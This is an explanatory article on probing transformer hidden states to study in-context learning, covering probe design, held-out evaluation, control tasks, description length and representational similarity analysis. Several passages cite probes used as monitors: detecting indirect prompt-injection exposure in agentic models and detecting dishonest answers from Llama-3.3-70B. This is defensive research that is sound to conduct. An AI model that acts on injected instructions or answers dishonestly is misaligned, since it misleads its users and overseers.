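# Probing transformer layers: what hidden states show about how language models behave and learn from context

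## Hidden states, in-context learning and the question of cause

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, which turn each piece of the text into a long vector of numbers and revise that vector in a series of layers. Researchers can record these vectors, called hidden states, and train a small second model, or probe, to predict a property of the text from them, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and remains among the most widely used tools for studying the internals of neural networks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

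Researchers also use probes to study in-context learning, the improvement a language model shows when its prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. The model processes these examples as part of the prompt, without any retraining. Several studies find that such examples change both the hidden states and the answers, and that probes then recover task-relevant properties more accurately. These findings do not establish that the change in the hidden states produces the better answers, although some of the studies infer that it does.

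### One prompt, layer by layer

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt with two complete pairs, "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci", followed by an unfinished one, "goodbye->". The fitting continuation is "au revoir".

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently, but suppose that each arrow is one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table it learned in training. In the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, each vector has 12,288 numbers. At this point the vector for the last arrow is the same as for the other two arrows, apart from information about its position, and contains nothing about goodbyes or French.

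The layers supply that. GPT-3 has 96 of them, and each has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation as two additions. If $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

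$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l}).$$

In these equations, each block adds an update to the old vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus forty updates, twenty from attention blocks and twenty from feed-forward blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream for one token after a given layer. Papers also call it an embedding, an activation or a latent representation, but they usually mean the same vector.

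Because layers add their outputs to the stream, information from one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

The attention block consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. A head copies transformed information from earlier token positions into the current one. For token $i$, it computes

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(h_i W_Q)(h_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

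The four matrices $W$ hold the head's trained weights, and $d_h$ is the size of the smaller space in which the head works, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The right-hand formula therefore settles how much attention token $i$ pays to each position $j$, and the left-hand formula settles what the head carries over from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. At the last arrow, one head might put most of its weight on "goodbye" and bring in the meaning of that word, while another might put its weight on "bonjour" and "merci" and bring in the fact that both are French. (This division of labour is only an illustration. Finding out what the heads of a real model do takes experiments.)

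The sum runs over $j \le i$, so a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. For example, the hidden state at "hello" cannot depend on "bonjour", which comes later. Because the hidden state at the last arrow can depend on the whole prompt, it is an obvious place to look for traces of the task.

After the final layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token $n$ by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(h_n^{L} W_U)$. If the prediction is good, "au" gets a high probability. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

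### What counts as in-context learning

Without the two complete pairs, the prompt is only "goodbye->", and the model might continue with a German word, a synonym, or a line of computer code in which the arrow means something else. The pairs make French translation by far the most likely reading. The two runs use the same weights and differ only in the text.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, calls this in-context learning and contrasts it with fine-tuning, in which developers update the weights on thousands of labelled examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has several, which for GPT-3 typically meant between 10 and 100, as many as would fit. Despite the word "learning", the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples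 or recognises one that it met in training, as a footnote in the paper makes clear. The translation prompt shows why that is hard to tell. Any large model has seen a great deal of French, and two pairs of words could hardly teach it the language, so they may only indicate which of many familiar tasks is wanted.

In-context learning also includes more than learning from few-shot prompts. Lampinen and colleagues propose that some kind of in-context learning occurs wherever earlier material in a sequence non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions, where loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. Such material can include instructions, role descriptions, explanations, and long patterned sequences without questions or answers. Below, *in-context learning* means any improvement on a task that comes from examples or other material in the prompt while the weights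 stay the same.

### What a probe adds

Suppose a researcher writes several hundred prompts like the one above, half with French answers and half with Spanish, and records the hidden state at the last arrow after layer 20. A probe takes this vector $h$ and predicts the language. In the simplest case it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ turns the result into class probabilities. The researcher fits the weights $W$ and $b$ on some of the prompts and tests them on the others. These fitted weights make the probe *parameterised*. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes such probes from techniques that train no weights of their own. One of these is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the pairwise similarities among hidden states with a pattern the researcher has predicted in advance. The distinction matters because a probe with trained weights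 may memorise its training examples, or work out the property from information that the model never combined. Its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the hidden states. RSA avoids this risk, which is why Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, combine it with "parameterized probing". Both techniques only observe the model, without changing anything in it while it runs.

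### Decodable, correlated, used

Probing studies can lead to three different claims, and a loose sentence such as "the model represents the target language in layer 20" could mean any of them.

The weakest claim is that the property is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states on prompts that were not used to train the probe. In the example, the probe can tell French prompts from Spanish ones. This finding is weaker than it sounds. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and argue that under a mild assumption a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence did. In the example, the French answers were already in the prompt. A successful probe shows that the information has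 reached a certain place in the model in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

A further claim is that decodability rises as behaviour improves. A researcher might vary the number of examples in the prompt from zero to ten and find that the probe's accuracy and the model's translations improve together. This correlation links the hidden states to behaviour, which decodability alone does not, but it doesn't show how the improvement comes about.

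The strongest of the three claims is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that removing or altering it in the hidden states would change the model's behaviour. If whatever distinguishes French from Spanish were removed at the last arrow, the model should lose its preference for "au revoir". If it were replaced with the Spanish version, the model should answer "adiós".

In an ordinary transformer, a probe can decode information from a hidden state even when the output does not depend on that information being there. In the translation prompt, suppose the probe reads the language perfectly from the last arrow after layer 20. The words "bonjour" and "merci" have their own hidden states, and attention heads in layer 25 can get the language directly from those positions. If French reaches the output only by that route, deleting the language information at the arrow after layer 20 would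 not change the answer. The probe's accuracy would still rise along with the quality of the answers, because more examples make the language more decodable both at the arrow and at the positions from which layer 25 draws.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to describe the general problem. The lowest rung covers associations, such as the fact that a hidden state predicts an answer. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. An association between a hidden state and an answer could also come from a common cause, such as an earlier state of the model that affects both. With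 in-context learning, the examples in the prompt are an obvious candidate for the common cause, since they influence everything that follows them.

A researcher could settle the matter by comparing the model's ordinary output with its output after setting the hidden state to some other value $\tilde{h}$. In Pearl's notation, the distribution of the second output is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed rather than observed. The most common intervention of this kind is *ablation*, which removes a component, a direction or a subspace while the model runs, to see what changes. A direction is a single line through the space of hidden states, and a subspace is a set of several such directions. If ablation damages the behaviour, the removed part was necessary for it under the conditions of the test. To show that a part is sufficient, the researcher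 has to produce the behaviour by supplying that part alone. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour can stay the same after ablation even if the model uses the removed information, because the model may also hold it in a second place, and that imperfect removal can damage other information.

Belinkov wrote in 2021 that early work had largely assumed that models use the information that can be decoded from their hidden states. Papers from 2026 still need to separate the two, including *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). The difficulty is partly due to the word "represent", whose definition is disputed. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents a property only if, among other conditions, it uses the information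 to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) contains the objection that a criterion tied to one task makes statements about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. The terms "decodable" and "used" avoid this dispute.

### The question and the evidence

When examples in a prompt change both a model's hidden states and its answers, does the change in hidden states cause the change in answers?

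In-context examples can change a model's answer only by changing the last token's final hidden state, because the output probabilities depend on nothing else that varies between prompts. Asking whether a change in hidden states causes the change in behavior is therefore informative only when the question is about something more specific, such as the slope of a line or the language of a translation, as a probe finds it at a certain layer, because the answer could then be no.

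Researchers have used six kinds of evidence to study how hidden states relate to in-context learning. In decoding studies, they use probes to find which properties can be recovered from which layers. In correlational studies, they test whether this recovery and the model's behaviour improve together. In erasure studies, they delete what a probe has found from the hidden states and check whether the model still performs. A fourth approach is to intervene on components, by switching off particular attention heads or transplanting their outputs into another prompt. Much of that work concerns induction circuits, which are groups of heads that continue a repeated sequence the way it went before. A fifth is to change the training so that a model develops without a suspected mechanism or acquires it earlier, and then measure how well the model learns from context. The sixth is theoretical. Researchers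 work out a procedure by which a network could learn from its prompt, mostly for small or simplified transformers, and derive from it what the hidden states should contain.

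## How a probe is trained and what its accuracy means

The main result of a decoding study is a probe's accuracy on prompts outside its training set. The researcher makes half a dozen choices before measuring this accuracy, and each can change the result even if the language model stays the same.

Suppose a researcher builds the French and Spanish prompts from 32 sets of example pairs, 16 with French answers and 16 with Spanish ones. Each set is followed by 8 different query words, one per prompt, which gives 256 prompts. The model has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, and the probe has to tell the French prompts from the Spanish ones.

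### Choosing a layer, a vector and a token

Every layer produces several vectors for each token: the output of its attention block, the output of its feed-forward block, and the residual stream after each addition. Researchers usually probe the residual stream. A single block's output contains only that block's update, so a probe on it can miss a property that an earlier layer added to the stream and that is still present there.

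Software conventions can also lead researchers to misread probe results. In the widely used Hugging Face library, the list of hidden states starts with the token embeddings, so anyone who mistakes the first entry for the first layer will mislabel every layer by one. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) describes a less obvious problem with the last entry. Yen probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, using a version of the library in which only the last entry has gone through a final rescaling step. The average length of the vectors fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, a drop that could be mistaken in a plot by layer for a late change in what the model computes. Yen also warns about prompts that begin with two copies of the beginning-of-sequence token, because the hidden states then belong to a slightly different prompt from the one the researcher intended.

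The choice of token matters because information in these models flows only forward through the text. A probe at the first arrow of the translation prompt would fail in any model, since no answer has appeared yet. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which looks for the capabilities a query requires, takes the hidden state at the final prompt token, before the model has generated anything. Reading later is also risky, because once the model has produced "au", a probe can get the language from the answer itself.

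Researchers have no rule for choosing the right layer in advance, so most fit a separate probe at each one. The layer that works best on the training material may not work best on other material. Yen trained probes on questions whose accompanying text contradicts the model's own knowledge, then applied them to the model's restatements of biographies with one altered year. Held-out accuracy on the questions was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On the biographies, layer 28 did better, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.63 at layer 20. (AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.) Combining layers doesn't always help. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes had a mean AUC of 0.964 on one layer and 0.956 on three adjacent layers joined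 together.

### Pooling over tokens

If the property belongs to a whole text, the researcher can pool the vectors of many tokens instead of relying on one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes the mean-pooled linear probe as

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} h_j ,$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the hidden states of the $n$ tokens at one layer. Averaging the vectors first and then scoring the average gives the same result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the tokens first, which also yields a heat map of where in the text the score comes from.

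Mean pooling dilutes a cue that appears in only a few tokens. If 10 tokens out of 400 contain it, they make up only a fortieth of the average. Max pooling, which usually keeps the largest value in each coordinate, avoids this, but a single odd token can then decide the result. Longer texts also have higher maxima because they have more tokens, so if the prompts of one class are longer, a max-pooled probe may only be measuring length. A probe on the last token alone works only if the model has gathered the property there in a readable form. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling because each hidden state contains only a compressed and filtered version of the context from earlier tokens.

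### Standardising and fitting

Next the researcher standardises each of the 5,120 coordinates by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Some coordinates have a far larger range than others, and one that runs from −100 to 100 needs only a hundredth of the weight of one that runs from −1 to 1 to have the same effect on the probe's output. Without standardisation, a penalty on large weights would therefore hardly affect the coordinate with the larger range. The means and standard deviations should come from the training prompts only, as in *Structured but Silent*, so that the test prompts don't influence the probe.

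The probe itself is $p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and the researcher chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises low probabilities for the correct labels. The second is the regularisation, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without it, training may never converge, because once a linear probe classifies every training prompt correctly, doubling all its weights always raises the probabilities it gives the correct labels and lowers the loss further. A probe that predicts a number, such as the slope of a line, can drop the softmax and minimise squared error instead.

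### Why only held-out accuracy counts

A linear probe on 256 prompts will get every training prompt right, whatever the labels are. To see why, give each prompt a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A perfect probe needs a vector $w$ and a number $b$ with

$$w^{\top}h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,256 .$$

These 256 linear equations in 5,121 unknowns have a solution for all $2^{256}$ possible labellings if the hidden states are in general position, which roughly means that none of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can separate $n$ such points under any labelling as long as $n \le d+1$. The researcher would therefore need at least 5,122 prompts before there could be some labelling that the probe couldn't separate. With only 256, the researcher can't learn anything about the hidden states from perfect training accuracy.

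So the researcher trains on 205 prompts and tests on the other 51. With coin-toss labels, accuracy on the 51 will be near 50%, but it will vary by chance. A probe that guesses gets 33 or more right, or 65%, about once in forty tries. If a researcher fits probes at all 40 layers and reports the best one, the probability that at least one reaches 65% by chance would be almost two thirds if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the actual probability is lower, but the problem remains. To avoid it, the researcher can choose the layer and $\lambda$ on a separate, third portion of the data and use the test portion only once.

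A random split can still make accuracy misleadingly high. The 256 prompts come from only 32 sets of examples, so almost every test prompt shares its example pairs with about six training prompts. The probe can then learn to recognise each set and recall its label. Held-out accuracy could be close to perfect even if the researcher gave the 32 sets random labels. Holding out whole sets, for instance 6 of the 32, prevents this. The experiment is also smaller than it looks, because the 48 prompts in those 6 sets are closer to 6 independent cases.

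*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that random splits had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model by putting siblings of test rows in the training data. Random splits can also lower accuracy. Yen's data came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. After a random split, the closest training example to a test text was often its twin, which had the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56. Sometimes grouping makes almost no difference, but a researcher has to try it to find out. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), ordinary and grouped splits agreed to within 0.003 AUC for all five models.

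### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out accuracy does not settle whether the model or the probe worked out the property.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

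| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large non-linear one can memorise nearly everything, so its extra tenth of a point over the linear probe is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and roughly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, the method researchers most often used to constrain their probes, did not reliably help.

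Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 versus 96.6) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both the linguistic task and the control task.

Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences, let alone prompts. The 32 example sets with random labels are close to a control task for prompts, since a probe can get those labels right only by recognising the set.

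### Can a layer hold more than the prompt?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the premise of control tasks. Its argument starts from the idea that a probe estimates mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$. For any probe $q$,

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits on new data. With French and Spanish equally common, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss is 0.15 bits, the hidden state holds at least 0.85 bits about the language. A better probe can only bring the estimate closer to the truth, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between extracting the property and learning the task.

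The same framework explains why hidden states hold exactly as much information about a property as the sentence $S$ itself. The assumption behind this is that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, so that one can recover the sentence from them. Neither running the model nor inverting it can add information, which gives

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;R(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;R^{-1}(R(S))\big) = I(T;S).$$

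Hidden states have the same mutual information with the probed property at every layer where they determine the text, whether or not the model has been trained, so mutual information cannot distinguish these layers.

The uniqueness of hidden states was an assumption in 2020, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for standard decoder-only transformers with smooth activation functions in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. With probability one over the random starting weights, and after any finite number of training steps, two different prompts give different final hidden states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. Exceptions occur only when someone deliberately constructs them, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding, or when a step like quantisation rounds the numbers.

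The last token's hidden state therefore identifies the whole translation prompt, so pooling can add no information, but it helps in practice because a real probe is not an ideal decoder. Layers differ in how easily a limited probe, trained on limited data, can extract the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* calls this ease of extraction and leaves its definition to later work. Its experiments show the need for one. In several languages, probes on the language model BERT extracted less about parts of speech than probes on simple word vectors without context, which is impossible for ideal probes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers a definition based on a version of mutual information for a learner with finite data. Under this definition, processing a text can increase the information available, which fits the intuition that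 a middle layer has made something clearer.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. They count the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. If the hidden states have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a few examples reveal it, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

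Their online code works in steps. The sender divides the labels into blocks $B_1,\dots,B_S$ and transmits the first block without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all $n$ labels have gone through. If $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_s$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$, the total is

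$$L = |B_1|\,\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_j \mid h_j)} .$$

For the 256 prompts, sending all the labels without a probe takes 256 bits. Suppose the first block has 16 prompts and a probe trained on them already gives the right language a probability of 0.9. Each of the other 240 labels then takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, and the total is about 52 bits. If the probe only becomes reliable after 128 prompts, the total is well over 128 bits, even if the final accuracy is the same. If the labels are random, the probe doesn't reduce the total.

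Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that has low selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a modest gap, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%), but the code length was still shorter for real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Code length was also steadier across random seeds, which could swap the first and second layers in the accuracy ranking while their code lengths stayed well apart. Researchers who already train probes on growing portions of the data can calculate code length with little extra work, and it seems a better default than accuracy for comparing layers.

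### Accuracy against complexity

A single score still depends on a choice about how much complexity to allow. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train probes of varying complexity and plot accuracy against complexity. For each representation, they keep the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, which they compare across representations.

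A linear probe's complexity can be measured by the rank of its weight matrix $W$ or by the nuclear norm of $W$, which is the sum of its singular values. For other probes, it can be measured by shuffling the labels and counting how many the probe can memorise. Unlike selectivity, this measure uses accuracy on the training set.

Their results are a reason not to always use the simplest probe. Very simple probes for part-of-speech tags did best with a one-hot code, which contains only the identity of the word, so their accuracy is a poor measure of how much grammar a representation encodes. This is partly because of the task, since looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English. On full dependency parsing, where the probe has to reconstruct the grammatical structure of the sentence, BERT did clearly better than the other representations. The area under its frontier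 was 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText word vectors and 0.32 for the one-hot code.

For in-context learning, a simple check is to train another probe on the raw word vectors of the prompt. If it does as well as a probe on layer 20, the property was already readable from the input, and the layer 20 result is little evidence of what the model has computed.

### Untrained models and random directions

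Another baseline keeps the probe and replaces the language model with one whose weights are random. Probe accuracy can still be surprisingly high. Voita and Titov randomised every ELMo weight above the word vectors, and accuracy on part-of-speech tags fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The online code length showed a much clearer difference, growing from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used the same baseline to test control tasks. They compared a linear and a non-linear probe on GPT-2 with a method that needs no separate classifier. They trained a short series of vectors, placed it in front of the input, and had GPT-2 predict the label as its next token. This method was the worst of the three by selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the non-linear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. However, it learned the least on its own when tested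 on a GPT-2 with random weights. There it reached only 13.1% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, about the same as always guessing the most common tag, while the non-linear probe reached 47.9% and the linear probe 38.8%.

Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. When they ran the control task on the random model too, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the non-linear probe, from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, and from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prompting method. Training a language model makes words easier to tell apart in its hidden states, which makes it easier to memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang's results on two ELMo layers had already suggested this. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing different probes on the same layer. Between layers or models, part of any difference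 may come from how clearly the hidden states show word identity.

On small test sets, it also helps to compare the trained probe with random directions. Yen scored the examples along 1,000 random directions per layer. At layer 28, 95% of these directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so a probe could easily have reached 0.85 there by chance. Even the trained probe's AUC of 0.98 was significant under only two of the three ways of drawing the directions, after correction for the number of layers.

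### Probe families in use in 2026

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compare four families of probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. In the table below, $A$ is the matrix of hidden states with one row per token, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is the pooling step. The last column gives the number of fitted weights, excluding bias terms, for hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

| Family | Score | Weights |
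|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\theta^{\top}\mathrm{Agg}(A)$ | 5,120 |
| Sparse autoencoder | $\theta^{\top}\mathrm{Agg}(Z_k)$ | 1,024 |
| Cosine similarity | $\cos(\mathrm{Agg}(A),\bar a^{+})-\cos(\mathrm{Agg}(A),\bar a^{-})$ | none |
| Attention | $\mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^{\top}A\,\theta_v$ | 10,240 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The probe uses only the $k = 1{,}024$ features whose averages differ most between the two classes. The cosine probe compares a text with the average positive example $\bar a^{+}$ and the average negative example $\bar a^{-}$. Its score is $(\hat a^{+}-\hat a^{-})^{\top}h/\lVert h\rVert$, where $\hat a^{+}$ and $\hat a^{-}$ are those averages scaled to length one, so it amounts to a linear probe whose direction comes from two averages instead of an optimisation.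 The attention probe learns how to pool the tokens, with $\theta_q$ setting each token's weight and $\theta_v$ giving each token's score.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well these probes work when positive examples are rare, as they would be if a model seldom misbehaved. They probed Gemma-2-9b for spam and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for dishonest answers, with as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positives, training on all available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. For the five best probes, the mean gain was 0.045 AUC on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by another language model added 0.026 AUC, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold lowered performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam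 is an easy concept for a modern model, so these figures may overstate how well the method works.

The number of examples a probe needs depends heavily on what it has to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies were within a few hundredths of their plateau after 80 conversations, while probes for whether a reply followed its instruction needed 350 or more. Within any one kind of conversation, all three concepts needed similarly few samples, a median of 7 to 11, to get half of the possible improvement. The instruction probes needed more data overall because examples of one way of ignoring an instruction did little to help them detect the others. A probe for "the task in the prompt" could well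 need many examples for the same reason, since tasks vary at least as much.

More flexible probes do not reliably perform better. In the prompt-injection study mentioned above, single-layer linear probes had AUCs between 0.948 and 0.972, depending on the layer, while probes with hidden layers using the same vectors had AUCs between 0.892 and 0.947.

### Why linear readouts work at all

A linear probe can succeed on a deep network, even though the network is non-linear, partly because attention heads and feed-forward blocks both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a layer could not pick out a non-linearly stored feature in that single step, which gives some reason to expect training to store features in a form that a linear map can read.

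Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Suppose a later part of the model reads a feature through a linear map, so the feature's value depends on the hidden state only through $w^{\top}h$ for some fixed vector $w$. If two prompts have the same value of the feature, then $w^{\top}h_1 = w^{\top}h_2$, and their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Everything relevant to the feature therefore lies in the same subspace for every prompt. If French reaches the output through such a map, it does so along the same directions whether the examples are greetings or animal names.

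The proof is short because it starts from a strong assumption, that the feature is linearly decodable. It then derives that the directions are stable. It can't show that a given property, such as the language of the examples, is linearly decodable.

An experiment in the same paper also supports this idea. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear output layer instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a solution known from earlier work, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable if no later part of the network has to read it linearly. In an ordinary transformer, the pressure towards linear form applies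 to what later layers read, so a property that they ignore, or read only after further processing, may stay in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites such a case, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages.

Linear probes may also succeed simply because high-dimensional vectors make almost anything linearly readable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can read nearly any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random non-linear features. In the paper's simulation, a network with random weights received an encoded version of two hidden numbers. At a width of about 100, a linear probe already recovered both almost perfectly.

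They therefore recommend also predicting the hidden state from the property and measuring how much of the hidden state's variance this explains. In the random network, the two numbers explained only about 20%. In networks of width 1,024 trained to output the numbers, they explained 78%, or 99% with strong regularisation, although the ordinary probe was perfect in both cases. Six pretrained vision models fell in between. The properties that the probes recovered so well explained more of the variance than in a random network, but were far from dominating the hidden states.

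## Hidden states before and after examples: the 2023 study of Llama-2 and Vicuna

A linear probe can recover a property perfectly even when that property accounts for little of the hidden state. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is more demanding because it compares whole hidden states. *Decoding In-Context Learning*, by Yousefi and colleagues, uses both methods and is the clearest example of a before-and-after design. The researchers gave two language models the same kind of problem with fewer and with more examples, and measured how the hidden states and the answers changed.

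The researchers studied Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and Vicuna-1.3 13B, a chatbot built on an earlier Llama model. Both have public weights, so the researchers could record hidden states and attention weights at any layer.

Yousefi and colleagues used RSA alongside the probe because RSA has no trained weights that could memorise the data. But RSA can miss information held in a small part of a vector. If only one direction out of thousands encoded a line's slope, the similarity between two whole vectors would hardly reflect it, whereas a probe could put all its weight on that direction. RSA is also practical for very large models, while the researchers considered automated searches for causal circuits not yet viable for models with tens of billions of parameters.

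### How RSA works

RSA comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented it as a way to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models. Nobody knew which unit of a model should correspond to which channel of a brain recording, and RSA does not need to match them. It measures how similar the responses to different stimuli are within each system, then compares these similarities between systems. Researchers can therefore test the same hypothesis on Llama-2 and Vicuna, even though their hidden states have different lengths.

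For each prompt $i$, the researchers took the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer and pooled them into a single vector $e_i$. They used max pooling for the main results and repeated the analysis with mean pooling. They then standardised the vectors and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{e_i^{\top} e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}.$$

A second matrix, $H$, contains the similarities the researchers predicted. For prompts about lines, $H_{ij}$ is 1 if the two lines have the same slope and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the entries of $H$ and those of $M$ is the *hypothesis alignment*.

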